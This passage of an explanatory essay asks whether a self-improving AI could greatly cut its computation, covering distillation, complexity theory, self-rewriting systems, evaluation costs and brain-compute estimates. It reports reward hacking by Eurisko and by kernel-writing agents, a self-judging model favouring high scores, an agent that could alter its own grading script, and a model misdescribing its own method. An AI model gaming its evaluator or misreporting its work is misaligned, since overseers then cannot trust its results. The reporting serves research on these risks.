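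The developer first has to compute the training answers by brute force. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish score about 530 million positions. Even if their network took no computation to train or run, it would have to choose about 530 million moves to save as much computation as the scoring used. A company that answers millions of similar questions a day would soon save that much, but a program that needs to answer one unusual question would do better to use brute force.

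Some accuracy is lost too, mostly in unusual cases. The 270-million-weight transformer failed 4.6% of the puzzles, while its teacher, Stockfish, failed 0.2%. The transformer also had trouble finishing games from winning positions. Stockfish can see a forced checkmate and count the moves to it, but the training data recorded every forced win as a 100% chance of winning. When several moves all looked perfect, the network might switch between plans, and sometimes it failed to win. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when both gave all five more than a 99% chance of winning.

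A distilled model is also harder to check. A search produces the expected line of play, which anybody can follow to look for mistakes, while the network produces only a percentage. The network also uses the same amount of computation on every position, whereas a search can run longer on hard ones. A sensible owner would therefore keep the original method available for hard or important cases, and the total saving depends on how many of those there are. If the original method still handles one question in ten, the whole system needs at least a tenth of the original computation.

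AI developers routinely use distillation, so the first human-level program may be a distilled model, with much of this saving already made.

### Savings that nobody can make

For some problems, mathematicians can prove that no method of a certain kind will do better than a given cost. Sorting is the standard example. Three names can stand in six possible orders. A program that compares two names at a time gets one of two answers from each comparison, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders, and it needs a third. In general, k comparisons distinguish at most 2^k orders, while n items can stand in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so the program needs at least

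log₂(n!) comparisons

in the worst case. For a million items this is about 18.5 million. Comparing every pair would take 500 billion. Merge sort, which sorts the two halves of a list separately and then merges them, never needs more than about 19 million. The step from comparing every pair to merge sort saves a factor of about 26,000, and after that nobody can ever save more than another 3%.

Such proofs apply only under narrow conditions. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern points out that programs rarely have to sort items using comparisons alone. To sort a million exam marks between 0 and 100, a program can go through them once, using 101 counters to record how many there are of each. This involves no comparisons between marks, so the limit doesn't apply.

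For many other problems, nobody knows of a method that is always both exact and fast, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible round trips, and each further city multiplies that number by at least 20. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the large class of problems whose solutions a program can check fast. Most researchers believe that NP differs from P, the class of problems that a program can solve fast. If they are right, no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but nobody has proved that the two classes differ.

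There is also no general procedure for finding the fastest version of a program. Such a procedure could be used to tell whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. For any program X, one could write a second program that reads a number n, runs X for n steps, and prints 1 if X has finished and 0 if it hasn't. If X never finishes, the fastest version of the second program would just print 0 without running X. If X does finish, the fastest version must sometimes print 1, so looking at the optimised program would reveal whether X ever finishes. A self-improving AI therefore can't have a perfect optimiser, but it doesn't need one to make a particular program much faster. Systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve look for faster programs by trial and error, without any guarantee of finding the fastest.

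Efficiency has a limit, even when nobody can calculate it. If a program does a fixed task on a given machine at a quarter of the best possible efficiency, its speed can double at most twice. For a program to shrink from 1,000 chips to one, as in the earlier example, the original must be at most 0.1% efficient.

### Does complexity theory put a cap on AI?

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Some writers have used it to argue that AI can never get far ahead of people. In Gwern's summary of the argument, most of the problems that an intelligent agent faces are in difficult classes such as NP-hard. Any agent can solve only small instances of them, so even the best agent would manage only slightly larger ones. This would bring slightly greater rewards, which would add up to little in the long run.

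Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, put numbers on this argument. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, then an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. The new AI would be about 1.41 times as intelligent as the team (the square root of 2), which is roughly 70% of 2. Naam also pointed to computational chemistry, which remains hard although a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a post on an investment firm's blog, Adams (2026) argues that computational hardness is a more reliable basis than "intelligence" for thinking about what AI can do.

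Gwern rejects almost every step of this argument. His most practical objection is that hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which few people need. Programs have solved travelling salesman problems of up to 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Small advantages can also matter a great deal. Gwern calculates that the best chess engine of 2016 would have scored 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and won about 99.8% of five-game matches. His reply to Naam's 70% figure is that an AI could copy itself and get a mind 100% as intelligent.

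Chess illustrates the first objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the question of whether White can force a win on an n × n board as an example of a problem that a computer can solve in principle but that is much harder in practice than, say, checking whether two numbers share a factor. In every known method, the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the board. Yet engines beat every human on the ordinary board without solving the game, because they only have to choose better moves than their opponents.

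The cost argument depends most on Gwern's point about constant factors. Complexity theorists deliberately ignore whether a method takes one second or a thousand, and study only how the time grows as the problem gets larger. But the cost argument is about exactly this kind of thousandfold saving. If each extra city doubles the work of finding a route, a program that becomes a thousand times more efficient can handle only about ten more cities, since 2^10 is 1,024. Naam would be right to find this unimpressive, but the program can still solve the original problem for a thousandth of the price.

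Gwern also notes that a powerful AI could acquire more computers, and that many copies could achieve what one can't. Both would make AI more powerful without reducing the computation its thinking requires. He concludes that we can infer little from complexity classes about what an AI could do, and that a useful limit would need a much more detailed analysis. This removes one reason to believe that an AI couldn't think with much less computation, but it is not evidence that a method for doing so exists.

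### McDermott's theorem

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that human-level AI would lead to something more intelligent if people built it by an "extendible method", one they could easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012) answered that no such methods exist unless P = NP. His formal version required each improved program to solve, in polynomial time, all the solvable problems up to a certain size in an NP-complete class (the hardest problems in NP), and that size had to grow with each improvement.

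In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) agree that P probably differs from NP but deny that this matters. They argue that an intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, who can't solve every NP-complete problem quickly either. Muehlhauser reported on LessWrong that he had sent McDermott this reply and that McDermott agreed with it. After a reader mentioned McDermott's complaint that Chalmers never showed existing methods to be extendible enough, Muehlhauser also conceded that the reply did not address everything he and Salamon disputed in McDermott's paper.

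In *The Singularity*, his reply to his critics, Chalmers says he needed only a small, finite amount of extendibility, enough to get from human-level AI to something somewhat better. McDermott had also objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions required each step to be at least a certain size, but he accepted that one could question whether such steps would continue, and he had no conclusive argument that they would. McDermott's objection therefore bears on premise 5, but not on a single large saving.

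### From chess to thinking in general

In chess, better methods can replace an enormous amount of computation, and complexity theory doesn't rule out something similar elsewhere. But this doesn't show that there is a method for thinking in general that needs little computation. Alpha-beta pruning depends on two players having opposite aims, so it doesn't help with writing a proof or diagnosing a fault.

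General-purpose methods have tended to save much less computation. A compiler, which translates code into instructions for a processor, has to handle any program it is given. Between about 1970 and 2001, compiler research made a typical program that works mostly with whole numbers run 3.3 times faster, and one that works mostly with decimals 8.1 times faster. Over a shorter period, better algorithms sped up the production-planning benchmark that Sotala cited by a factor of 43,000. If general thinking is a collection of many different skills, an AI may have to find a separate saving for each, and the skills it can't improve will soon account for most of the computation. One discovery could reduce the computation for all of them if most skills depend on a few common operations. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, although the yearly fall in the computation that language models need gives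 some indirect evidence.

Good training examples are also much easier to obtain in chess than in AI research. Stockfish could score a move in 50 milliseconds, and Ruoss and colleagues collected 15.3 billion scores. To distil its own judgement about AI research, a program would need many examples of good research decisions, and checking whether a single decision was good might take weeks of experiments.

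## How could a program rewrite its own thinking?

Suppose a program sorts a million names by comparing every pair, and can read its own source code. It finds the loop that makes the comparisons, recognises that it is a slow way to sort, and replaces it with merge sort. It now makes about 19 million comparisons instead of 500 billion, and the rest of the program works as before. Early writers on self-improvement, such as Yudkowsky with his seed AI, had something like this in mind. They imagined a program whose code was text, with each passage doing a job that a reader could identify. A program that understood the job could look for a way to do it with less computation.

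Neural networks don't fit this picture, because what a model can do depends far more on its weights than on the code that runs it. Someone reading the weights of a 27-billion-weight model nonstop, at one per second, would need about 855 years. They would learn almost nothing, because no single weight represents carrying the one or the rules of chess. Each ability depends on many weights, which also contribute to many other abilities. A model's description of its own methods may not help either. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described a way of adding that it had not used.

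So a program of this kind can read and overwrite every weight and still not know what to change. But Premise 3 doesn't require it to edit the weights directly. The program could instead change the code that runs the model, the scaffold, or the process that trains a replacement, and much of this is still ordinary text.

### Two early designs

Eurisko, the Lenat program that Yudkowsky admired, consisted of explicit rules, some of which could generate, alter and evaluate other rules. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a popular Chinese-language history of self-improving AI, recounts its best-known success, in a game of space battles called Traveller TCS. Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles and adjusted its strategy after defeats. It won the national championship in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules.

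Eurisko also scored its rules for usefulness, and a rule's score rose when it took part in a discovery. One rule made no important discoveries of its own, but it added its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made one, and its score rose almost to the maximum. Researchers now call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure. Reward hacking is especially harmful in self-improvement because the program keeps and builds on whatever scores well.

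The Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, would avoid such mistakes by demanding proof. It could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving mathematically that the change was worth making. The condition is roughly

expected utility of making the change > expected utility of not making it

where utility is whatever the builders want the machine to maximise.

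The proofs are hard to find. To prove that a new way of judging chess positions wins more games, the machine would need a mathematical description of its opponents. Playing a few thousand games would provide enough evidence for practical purposes, but not a proof. Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the design, showed that a formal system of this kind cannot prove some true statements, so the machine might have to pass up some useful changes. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such proofs as generally impractical and notes that later systems test their changes instead. In this respect, those systems are closer to Eurisko than to the Gödel machine, and they share Eurisko's weakness.

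A change that passes a test may have made the program cheaper to run, more able at some task, or better at making further improvements, but one of these gains doesn't guarantee the others. If a chess program halves the computation it needs, it becomes cheaper to run, and its owner can use the freed computation to search deeper and get better moves, but the program may be no better at finding another saving. Only a gain in the ability to make further improvements is recursive. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey that has not been peer reviewed, that optimising a system repeatedly doesn't by itself amount to recursive improvement.

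### Changing the code that runs or trains the model

The code for running and training a network is ordinary text, so a program can edit it much as the early writers imagined. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to do this. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each candidate. AlphaEvolve takes earlier programs from a database and has the language models modify them. It compiles and scores the results, then adds the best correct programs to the database. It also keeps a variety of programs in the database so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

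*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve found two rules relevant to the cost of AI. One assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The other divides up large matrix multiplications in the code that trains Gemini, Google's language model.

Recovering 0.7% is worth a lot of money to Google, but the cost argument needs much larger savings. A program would have to find about 330 independent savings of this size to reduce its computation tenfold, since 1.007^330 is about 10. The scheduling rule also leaves less hardware idle without reducing the computation that any program needs. The matrix rule comes closer to self-improvement, since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models. But people chose the problem and wrote the evaluator, and a slightly cheaper training run doesn't make the next Gemini better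 at finding such rules.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a much larger gain on a small task. The company gives each new version of Claude some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

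These figures depend on how slow the starting code was, so they don't carry over to Anthropic's own training runs. Expert engineers have worked on the code for those runs for years, and it is unlikely to have room for another 52-fold speedup. The comparison with a researcher also doesn't establish how far a researcher would get in a month. The task does show that Claude became far more able at this kind of work in under a year, but Anthropic produced that change by training new models, and the test contributed nothing to it. People also set the goal and the correctness checks in advance.

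### Changing the scaffold

A program can also rewrite its scaffold without changing its weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaces the proofs with tests. Its agents write software using a language model whose weights stay fixed. An agent rewrites its own code, the system tests the new version on programming tasks, and an archive keeps versions for later rounds to build on. An agent that gets better at programming should also get better at rewriting itself, since its own code is a program. Srikanth and colleagues point out that this uses skill at software engineering as a proxy for skill at improving agents. An agent could become much better at fixing bugs without having better ideas about how to design agents.

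Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI tried to select for research ability more directly. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits a program to raise its score, and stops when the agent has spent a fixed amount of money. Its tasks include training machine-learning models, devising heuristics for combinatorial problems and improving the scaffolds of other agents. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The new version replaces the old one only if it scores higher on data that the research agent can't see.

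In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which the training tasks had not covered. In two further runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites. The language models stayed the same throughout. Gemini 3 Flash did the research, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the rewriting.

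Part of the improvement came from a saving like those in the cost argument. The starting agent put the full history of its attempts into each prompt for a new or improved solution, so its prompts kept growing. The final agent used a short summary instead, and added recurring error messages only when at least 15% of its attempts had bugs. A typical prompt became 7 times shorter on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others, so the agent could make more attempts on a fixed budget. However, Srikanth and colleagues had deliberately started from a pared-down agent, which left more improvements for the system to find. The final agent's grade was only about 4% higher than that of the engineers' agent.

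The research agent therefore got more done for the same money, but the engineers' agent did all the rewriting during those eight days. To find out whether a self-improved agent would do the rewriting better, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They had the best version from the first 50 steps compete with the engineers' agent at improving a copy of that version, with three runs of 50 steps each. The self-improved agent could clearly do the job. Its runs ended at an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the engineers' agent, and it came close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40. But Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs each too few to conclude anything, so there is no good evidence that the self-improved agent did the job better.

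### Changing the weights

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of premise 3. The November 2026 experiment let the 27-billion-weight version of the language model Qwen3.5 edit its own weights. Developers normally change weights with an optimiser, a procedure that calculates how to adjust each one to reduce the model's errors. Fan and colleagues blocked this and required every change to come from code that the model wrote. They gave the model its marked answers to practice maths problems and a Python session in which it could read and overwrite its weights. It could also run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or record its internal activity.

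Most of Qwen3.5's failures came from running out of tokens before finishing an answer. In one session, this happened to 80.5% of its answers, while 96% of the finished ones were correct. In its most successful edit, the model raised one setting by 0.5 in all 48 of the layers that keep a running summary of the text so far. According to the model's own explanation, this made older material fade faster, so long reasoning got stuck less often. On 490 new problems with eight answers each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 63.8%, and the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%.

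In eight consecutive sessions run by Fan and colleagues, the original model edited a fresh copy of its original weights each time, so the improvements did not compound. The model submitted nothing in five of the sessions, and its edits from the other three scored 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. The researchers counted each edit as replacing the one before and write that accuracy only rose, but three unrelated results come out in rising order one time in six. Having an edited model work on its own weights would test recursion, and they list this as a future step.

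A second experiment tested whether the model could find a fault in its weights. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with strong random noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy from 58.5% to zero. They then told the undamaged model only that some of the copy's values were corrupt. It found the right matrix and capped the extreme values, which brought the copy's accuracy back to 33.0%. It also capped values in 19 undamaged matrices. Repairing only the damaged matrix would have restored accuracy to 55.0%, so the unnecessary edits lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points. The fault was also easy to spot, since one weight was 1,397 times the typical size in its matrix. Noise about a third as strong had done the model little harm.

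The edits made the original model better at maths. They probably also made it slightly cheaper to run, since an answer that finishes early takes less computation than one that runs to the limit. They couldn't have made it much cheaper, because the rules allowed the model to replace its weights only with an equal number of new ones, so it still needs as much memory and about as many operations for each token.

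### Training a successor

A program will probably have to become a different, smaller model to run on far fewer chips. It could design that model and train it from scratch, or distil its own abilities into it. This gives the program more freedom than editing its own weights, since it can choose the successor's size, structure and training data. The program also doesn't have to understand its own weights, because training finds the new ones.

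But each attempt is expensive. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of training text. A model with 27 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × 27 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 operations

The 1,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would take about 19 days at full speed. One of the weight-editing sessions took a few hours on a single chip, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the chip time. A program could try its ideas on small models first, but they may not work on large ones. For example, Anthropic had Claude-powered agents investigate how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Their experimental results were excellent but did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

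Parts of the process already exist. In STaR, a 2022 method that Huxiu describes, a model writes out its reasoning on questions with known answers. It is then trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the new version writes the next batch. In SEAL, which Fan and colleagues discuss, the model also writes its own training data and chooses some of the training settings. Both methods use an ordinary optimiser to change the weights. Huxiu also reports that most agents on a test called AI4AI-Bench did not modify the core learning algorithm, though a large saving in training would probably have to come from changing it.

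Anthropic says Claude could someday design and train its own successor. It finds that Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that people are still much better at choosing goals. In their survey, Wu and colleagues conclude that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. They find no proof of self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

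### Checking that a change did no harm

After replacing its sorting method, a program can run both versions on the same lists, confirm that they agree and time them. Most changes to a mind are much harder to test, partly because of chance. Suppose the old version of a program answers 57% of questions correctly and the new one 58%. If each version answers n separate questions, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

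√(2 × 0.57 × 0.43 ÷ n)

With 490 questions, the standard error of the difference between two versions' scores is about 3.2 percentage points, roughly three times a one-point gain. Each version has to answer about 20,000 questions to reduce that error to half a point, which is small enough to detect a one-point gain. Detecting a half-point gain takes four times as many questions.

Researchers can reduce these numbers by giving both versions the same questions, as Fan and colleagues did, but even then a check of practical size can give a misleading result. Before their model submitted an edit, it received the result of a check on 256 reserved problems, with two answers to each problem. The table compares these checks with the final tests, in percentage points.

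| Session | Gain in the check, with standard error | Gain on 490 new problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5 ± 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6.6 ± 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 2.5 ± 1.2 | 6.6 |

The edits from sessions 1 and 8 looked equally good in the check, but in the final test the session 1 edit was nearly useless and the session 8 edit was the best. Part of the difference may be due to the length limit, which rose from 4,096 tokens in the check to 16,384 in the final test.

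The more changes a program tests, the more useless ones are likely to pass by luck. If it tests 100 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of appearing to help, about five will pass. In AIDE², a rewrite that passes by luck becomes the version that later rewrites start from. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one such mistake can derail the rest of the search.

A test also can't detect harm to abilities it doesn't cover. The 490 problems were all maths, so they can't show whether the edited model had become worse at translation. A badly chosen test can even make harm impossible to detect. The 9-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so its score couldn't fall. It then submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero.

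### What the checking costs

All this testing takes computation, and in some systems it takes most of the computation used for self-improvement. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, had agents work through 105 tasks in software repositories and 89 in a computer terminal, using two language models. They counted the tokens the agents used to improve themselves as well as those used on the tasks. Three of the methods, Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, repeatedly reran agents on recent tasks to decide which changes to keep. These reruns accounted for 74.8%, 78.1% and 93.6% of their improvement tokens, respectively.

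Zhang and colleagues compared them with a much simpler method. After every four tasks, the model revised a short note about its failures, which it then read before later tasks. It did not test the note at all. These are the results for one of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on the terminal tasks, with tokens in millions:

| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens for the tasks | Tokens for improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
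| No improvement | 69.7% | 186 | 0 |
| Meta-Harness | 77.5% | 184 | 578 |
| EvoSkill | 71.9% | 182 | 716 |
| RRSI | 74.2% | 187 | 418 |
| Simple notes | 78.7% | 214 | 0.3 |

With both models and on both sets of tasks, the notes matched or beat the accuracy of all three methods while using 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens on average. The study used only one order of tasks and did not repeat its runs, so small differences in accuracy may be due to chance. It also doesn't show that the three methods' checks were unnecessary, since they may have kept out harmful changes.

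Meta-Harness's agent used 30 million fewer tokens on the 89 tasks than the agent with notes, but improving it had taken 578 million. If it stopped improving and kept saving tokens at the same rate, it would need roughly another 1,600 tasks to make up the difference. The first human-level AI would presumably have far more work than that, and would soon recover the computation it used to improve itself. But it would have to use a lot of computation before it saved any, and a long series of small improvements might never save as much as checking them used.

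Faster checks may be possible. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) describes ELITE, a system from November 2026 that generates several rewrites of an agent, reads their code and combines the compatible parts, without scoring each rewrite on the full set of tasks. ELITE solved 85.6% of the problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, compared with 86.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but its improvement process took about a ninth of the time.

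### Gaming the evaluator

More tests don't help if a program can raise its score without improving, as Eurisko's rule did. Srikanth and colleagues looked for this problem, called reward hacking, in tasks where the agents wrote kernels, small programs that carry out a network's basic operations on a chip. An agent's score depended on how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into real training code to see how much of the speedup remained. They found reward hacking in 55% of 38 cases for the starting AIDE² agent, 32% for the final one and 39% for the engineers' agent.

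The fall in misleading speedups is encouraging because AIDE² had not selected for it, but it amounts to nine cases, and Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused it. The result is also a warning for the cost argument, because these agents were supposed to save computation, and the final agent's speedup was still misleading in almost a third of cases.

Models that judge their own work can go wrong in a similar way. In a method called Meta-Rewarding, a model judges both its answers and its judgements of them. Huxiu reports that the model gradually came to favour high scores when judging its judgements.

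The usual defence is to deny the program access to its evaluator. AIDE² hides the data it uses for grading, and Fan and colleagues reserved problems that their model couldn't read. But the final AIDE² agent contained a patch for a scoring script that failed every test case whenever one crashed. Srikanth and colleagues note that the agent repaired this flaw rather than exploiting it. Even so, the agent's code could affect a test that graded it, and a later patch might exploit a flaw instead.

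Changes that only save computation are easier to check in one respect, because the original program can serve as the standard, however much computation it needs. A tester can compare its answers with those of the new version, even on questions that have no answer key. The ability to improve things has no comparable standard, so a tester has to let both versions try to improve something and see which gets further. The ignition test did this with 300 steps in all, three times as many as the eight-day run, and still didn't show which agent was better.

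## How much hardware does human-level thinking need, and how fast is software reducing it?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thought does not require a building full of chips. If the first human-level program needs such a building, the brain is already an example of something that uses far less power, which gives premise 1 some support. But neurons may use less energy per operation than chips do, and rewriting the software would not give chips that advantage. A rewrite can only reduce the number of operations, and only if the program uses more than it needs, so the useful comparison is in FLOP/s.

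### How much computation does a brain do?

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways of estimating the FLOP/s that would be enough to match the brain's performance. He relies most on the mechanistic method, which adds up the work of modelling the brain's parts. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another. Each carries a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, and a computer might need 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal. Multiplying the low figures together, and then the high ones, gives

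10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose work machines can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, partly because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. The limit method uses physics to set a maximum. At body temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts is enough for at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations than that. The communication method is based on how much information moves around the brain, and Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

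He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He calls these numbers back-of-the-envelope, and neuroscientists have no consensus on them.

Nvidia's H100, an accelerator chip that went on sale in 2022, does about 10^15 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in AI. That is as much computation as a brain needs by Carlsmith's central guess, though the chip draws up to 700 watts, 35 times as much power as a brain. Matching a brain's computation would take a hundred H100s if the true figure is 10^17 FLOP/s, or a hundredth of one if it is 10^13.

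The same uncertainty affects premise 1. The program in the earlier example, at 10^18 FLOP/s, used a thousand times more computation than the brain if the brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, but only ten times more if the brain needs 10^17. The possible improvement could also be larger than either figure because, as Carlsmith points out, the most efficient way to do a task doesn't have to resemble the brain's way.

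### Why enough FLOP/s is not enough

Chips of roughly this speed have been on sale for years, but nobody has demonstrated human-level thinking on one. Part of the reason may be memory, since a chip that has to wait for data can't use all its FLOP/s. One brain simulation that Carlsmith mentions would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. Its builder didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

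The larger obstacle is finding the right software. With neural networks, this means training, which takes far more computation than running the trained network. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, about a billion times more.

Learning also takes computation. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 operations by the age of thirty. Training the 27-billion-weight model in the earlier example would take 1.6 × 10^24. On these figures, developers can already train a medium-sized model with as much computation as a brain performs in thirty years, yet such models still fall well short of a capable adult. This would mean they need a better way to learn, or better experience to learn from. But if the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, it performs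 about 10^26 operations in that time, and the model's training would use only a small fraction of that.

Running a current model of this size at 100 tokens a second takes 5.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about half the low end of Carlsmith's range. A human-level program may well have many more weights and need long stretches of reasoning for each answer, so this figure doesn't refute premise 1. But most of the waste might be in training, or in the amount of text the program has to write before it reaches an answer, rather than in the computing power it needs at each moment.

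### Could human-level AI fit on a gaming card?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks human-level AI will need very little hardware from the start. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that one consumer graphics card could train it from scratch and run it at human speed. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computation that training a large language model took in 2022.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm made of about 100 million repeating units. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, and it changed little after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rocket ships without anybody redesigning their brains for each new job. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found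 and that language models lack. He thinks developers make up for this with enormous amounts of computation and engineering.

The figures are at least consistent with one another. A card that does 10^14 FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in a year, roughly a five-hundredth of what training the 27-billion-weight model requires. But Byrnes bases his guess on his own views about what the brain computes, and he leaves defending them to another post.

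Byrnes argues that such a valuable method could exist even though nobody has found it yet. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but he gives a few examples of ideas that people could have had much earlier, including wheels on suitcases. He also notes that mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and that its proof may still turn out to be short. This is a fair answer to the claim that no such method can exist because somebody would already have found it. But it gives little reason to expect one soon, since a design that fits in a small genome may still be very hard to find.

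AI companies are betting on more computation instead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the computation used in notable frontier training runs has grown by about 4.5 times a year since 2010. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) observes that progress in algorithms has historically depended on this growth. Byrnes can reply that this is true of one family of methods. He points out that transformers and the older networks they replaced follow different curves of performance against computation, so a new kind of AI could follow yet another.

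If Byrnes is right, premise 1 is false, because the first human-level program would already run on cheap hardware, without any program having to rewrite itself. He says explicitly that his scenario doesn't need recursive self-improvement.

### Hardware that is waiting for software

A hardware overhang can arise when chips improve faster than AI software. Muehlhauser and Salamon imagined that computing power would keep getting cheaper while the algorithms for general intelligence proved extremely hard to find. By the time somebody found them, there would be so much cheap hardware that copies of the AI could soon outnumber people.

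*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a common argument that cheap hardware would bring human-level AI before 2060. Its proponents expected processing power beyond the brain's to become inexpensive within a few decades, and the software to follow within another two decades. Sandberg summarised his and Shulman's conclusion in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010): an early explosion in AI progress, if one happens, will probably be slower and more predictable than a later one, because less hardware will be available when the software arrives.

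The cost argument instead starts with developers creating the software before the hardware to run it has become cheap, an alternative that AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes. The program in the earlier example starts this way, occupying all 1,000 chips. Once it needs only one chip, the other 999 become available, which creates the overhang.

A human-level neural network might instead create an overhang as soon as its training ends. If the 1,000-chip cluster had just trained the 27-billion-weight model, each chip could in principle run about 185 copies at 5.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per copy, and the whole cluster could run 185,000. Memory limits would reduce these numbers considerably, and a human-level model might be much larger. But anyone with enough chips to train a model this way will usually be able to run many copies of it, whether or not it ever improves itself.

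The first human-level program may not be close to the best possible efficiency, even if its developers have already made the easy savings in computation. Developers worked just as hard to save computation five years ago, and their successors still found ways to do the same things with much less. If that continues, programs written a few years after the first human-level one will match it with much less computation, and how much less depends on how fast software improves.

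### Three times a year, or sixty?

Researchers usually measure software progress by the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If the same result takes 300 units of compute one year and 100 the next, software has improved threefold.

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation Epoch AI. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models built between 2012 and 2023 and found that the computation needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year.

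Such historical data can mislead because the developers with the most chips in a given year may also have had the best algorithms, which makes it hard to tell which of the two produced the better model. One correction for this kind of bias might reduce the estimated total by about a factor of ten.

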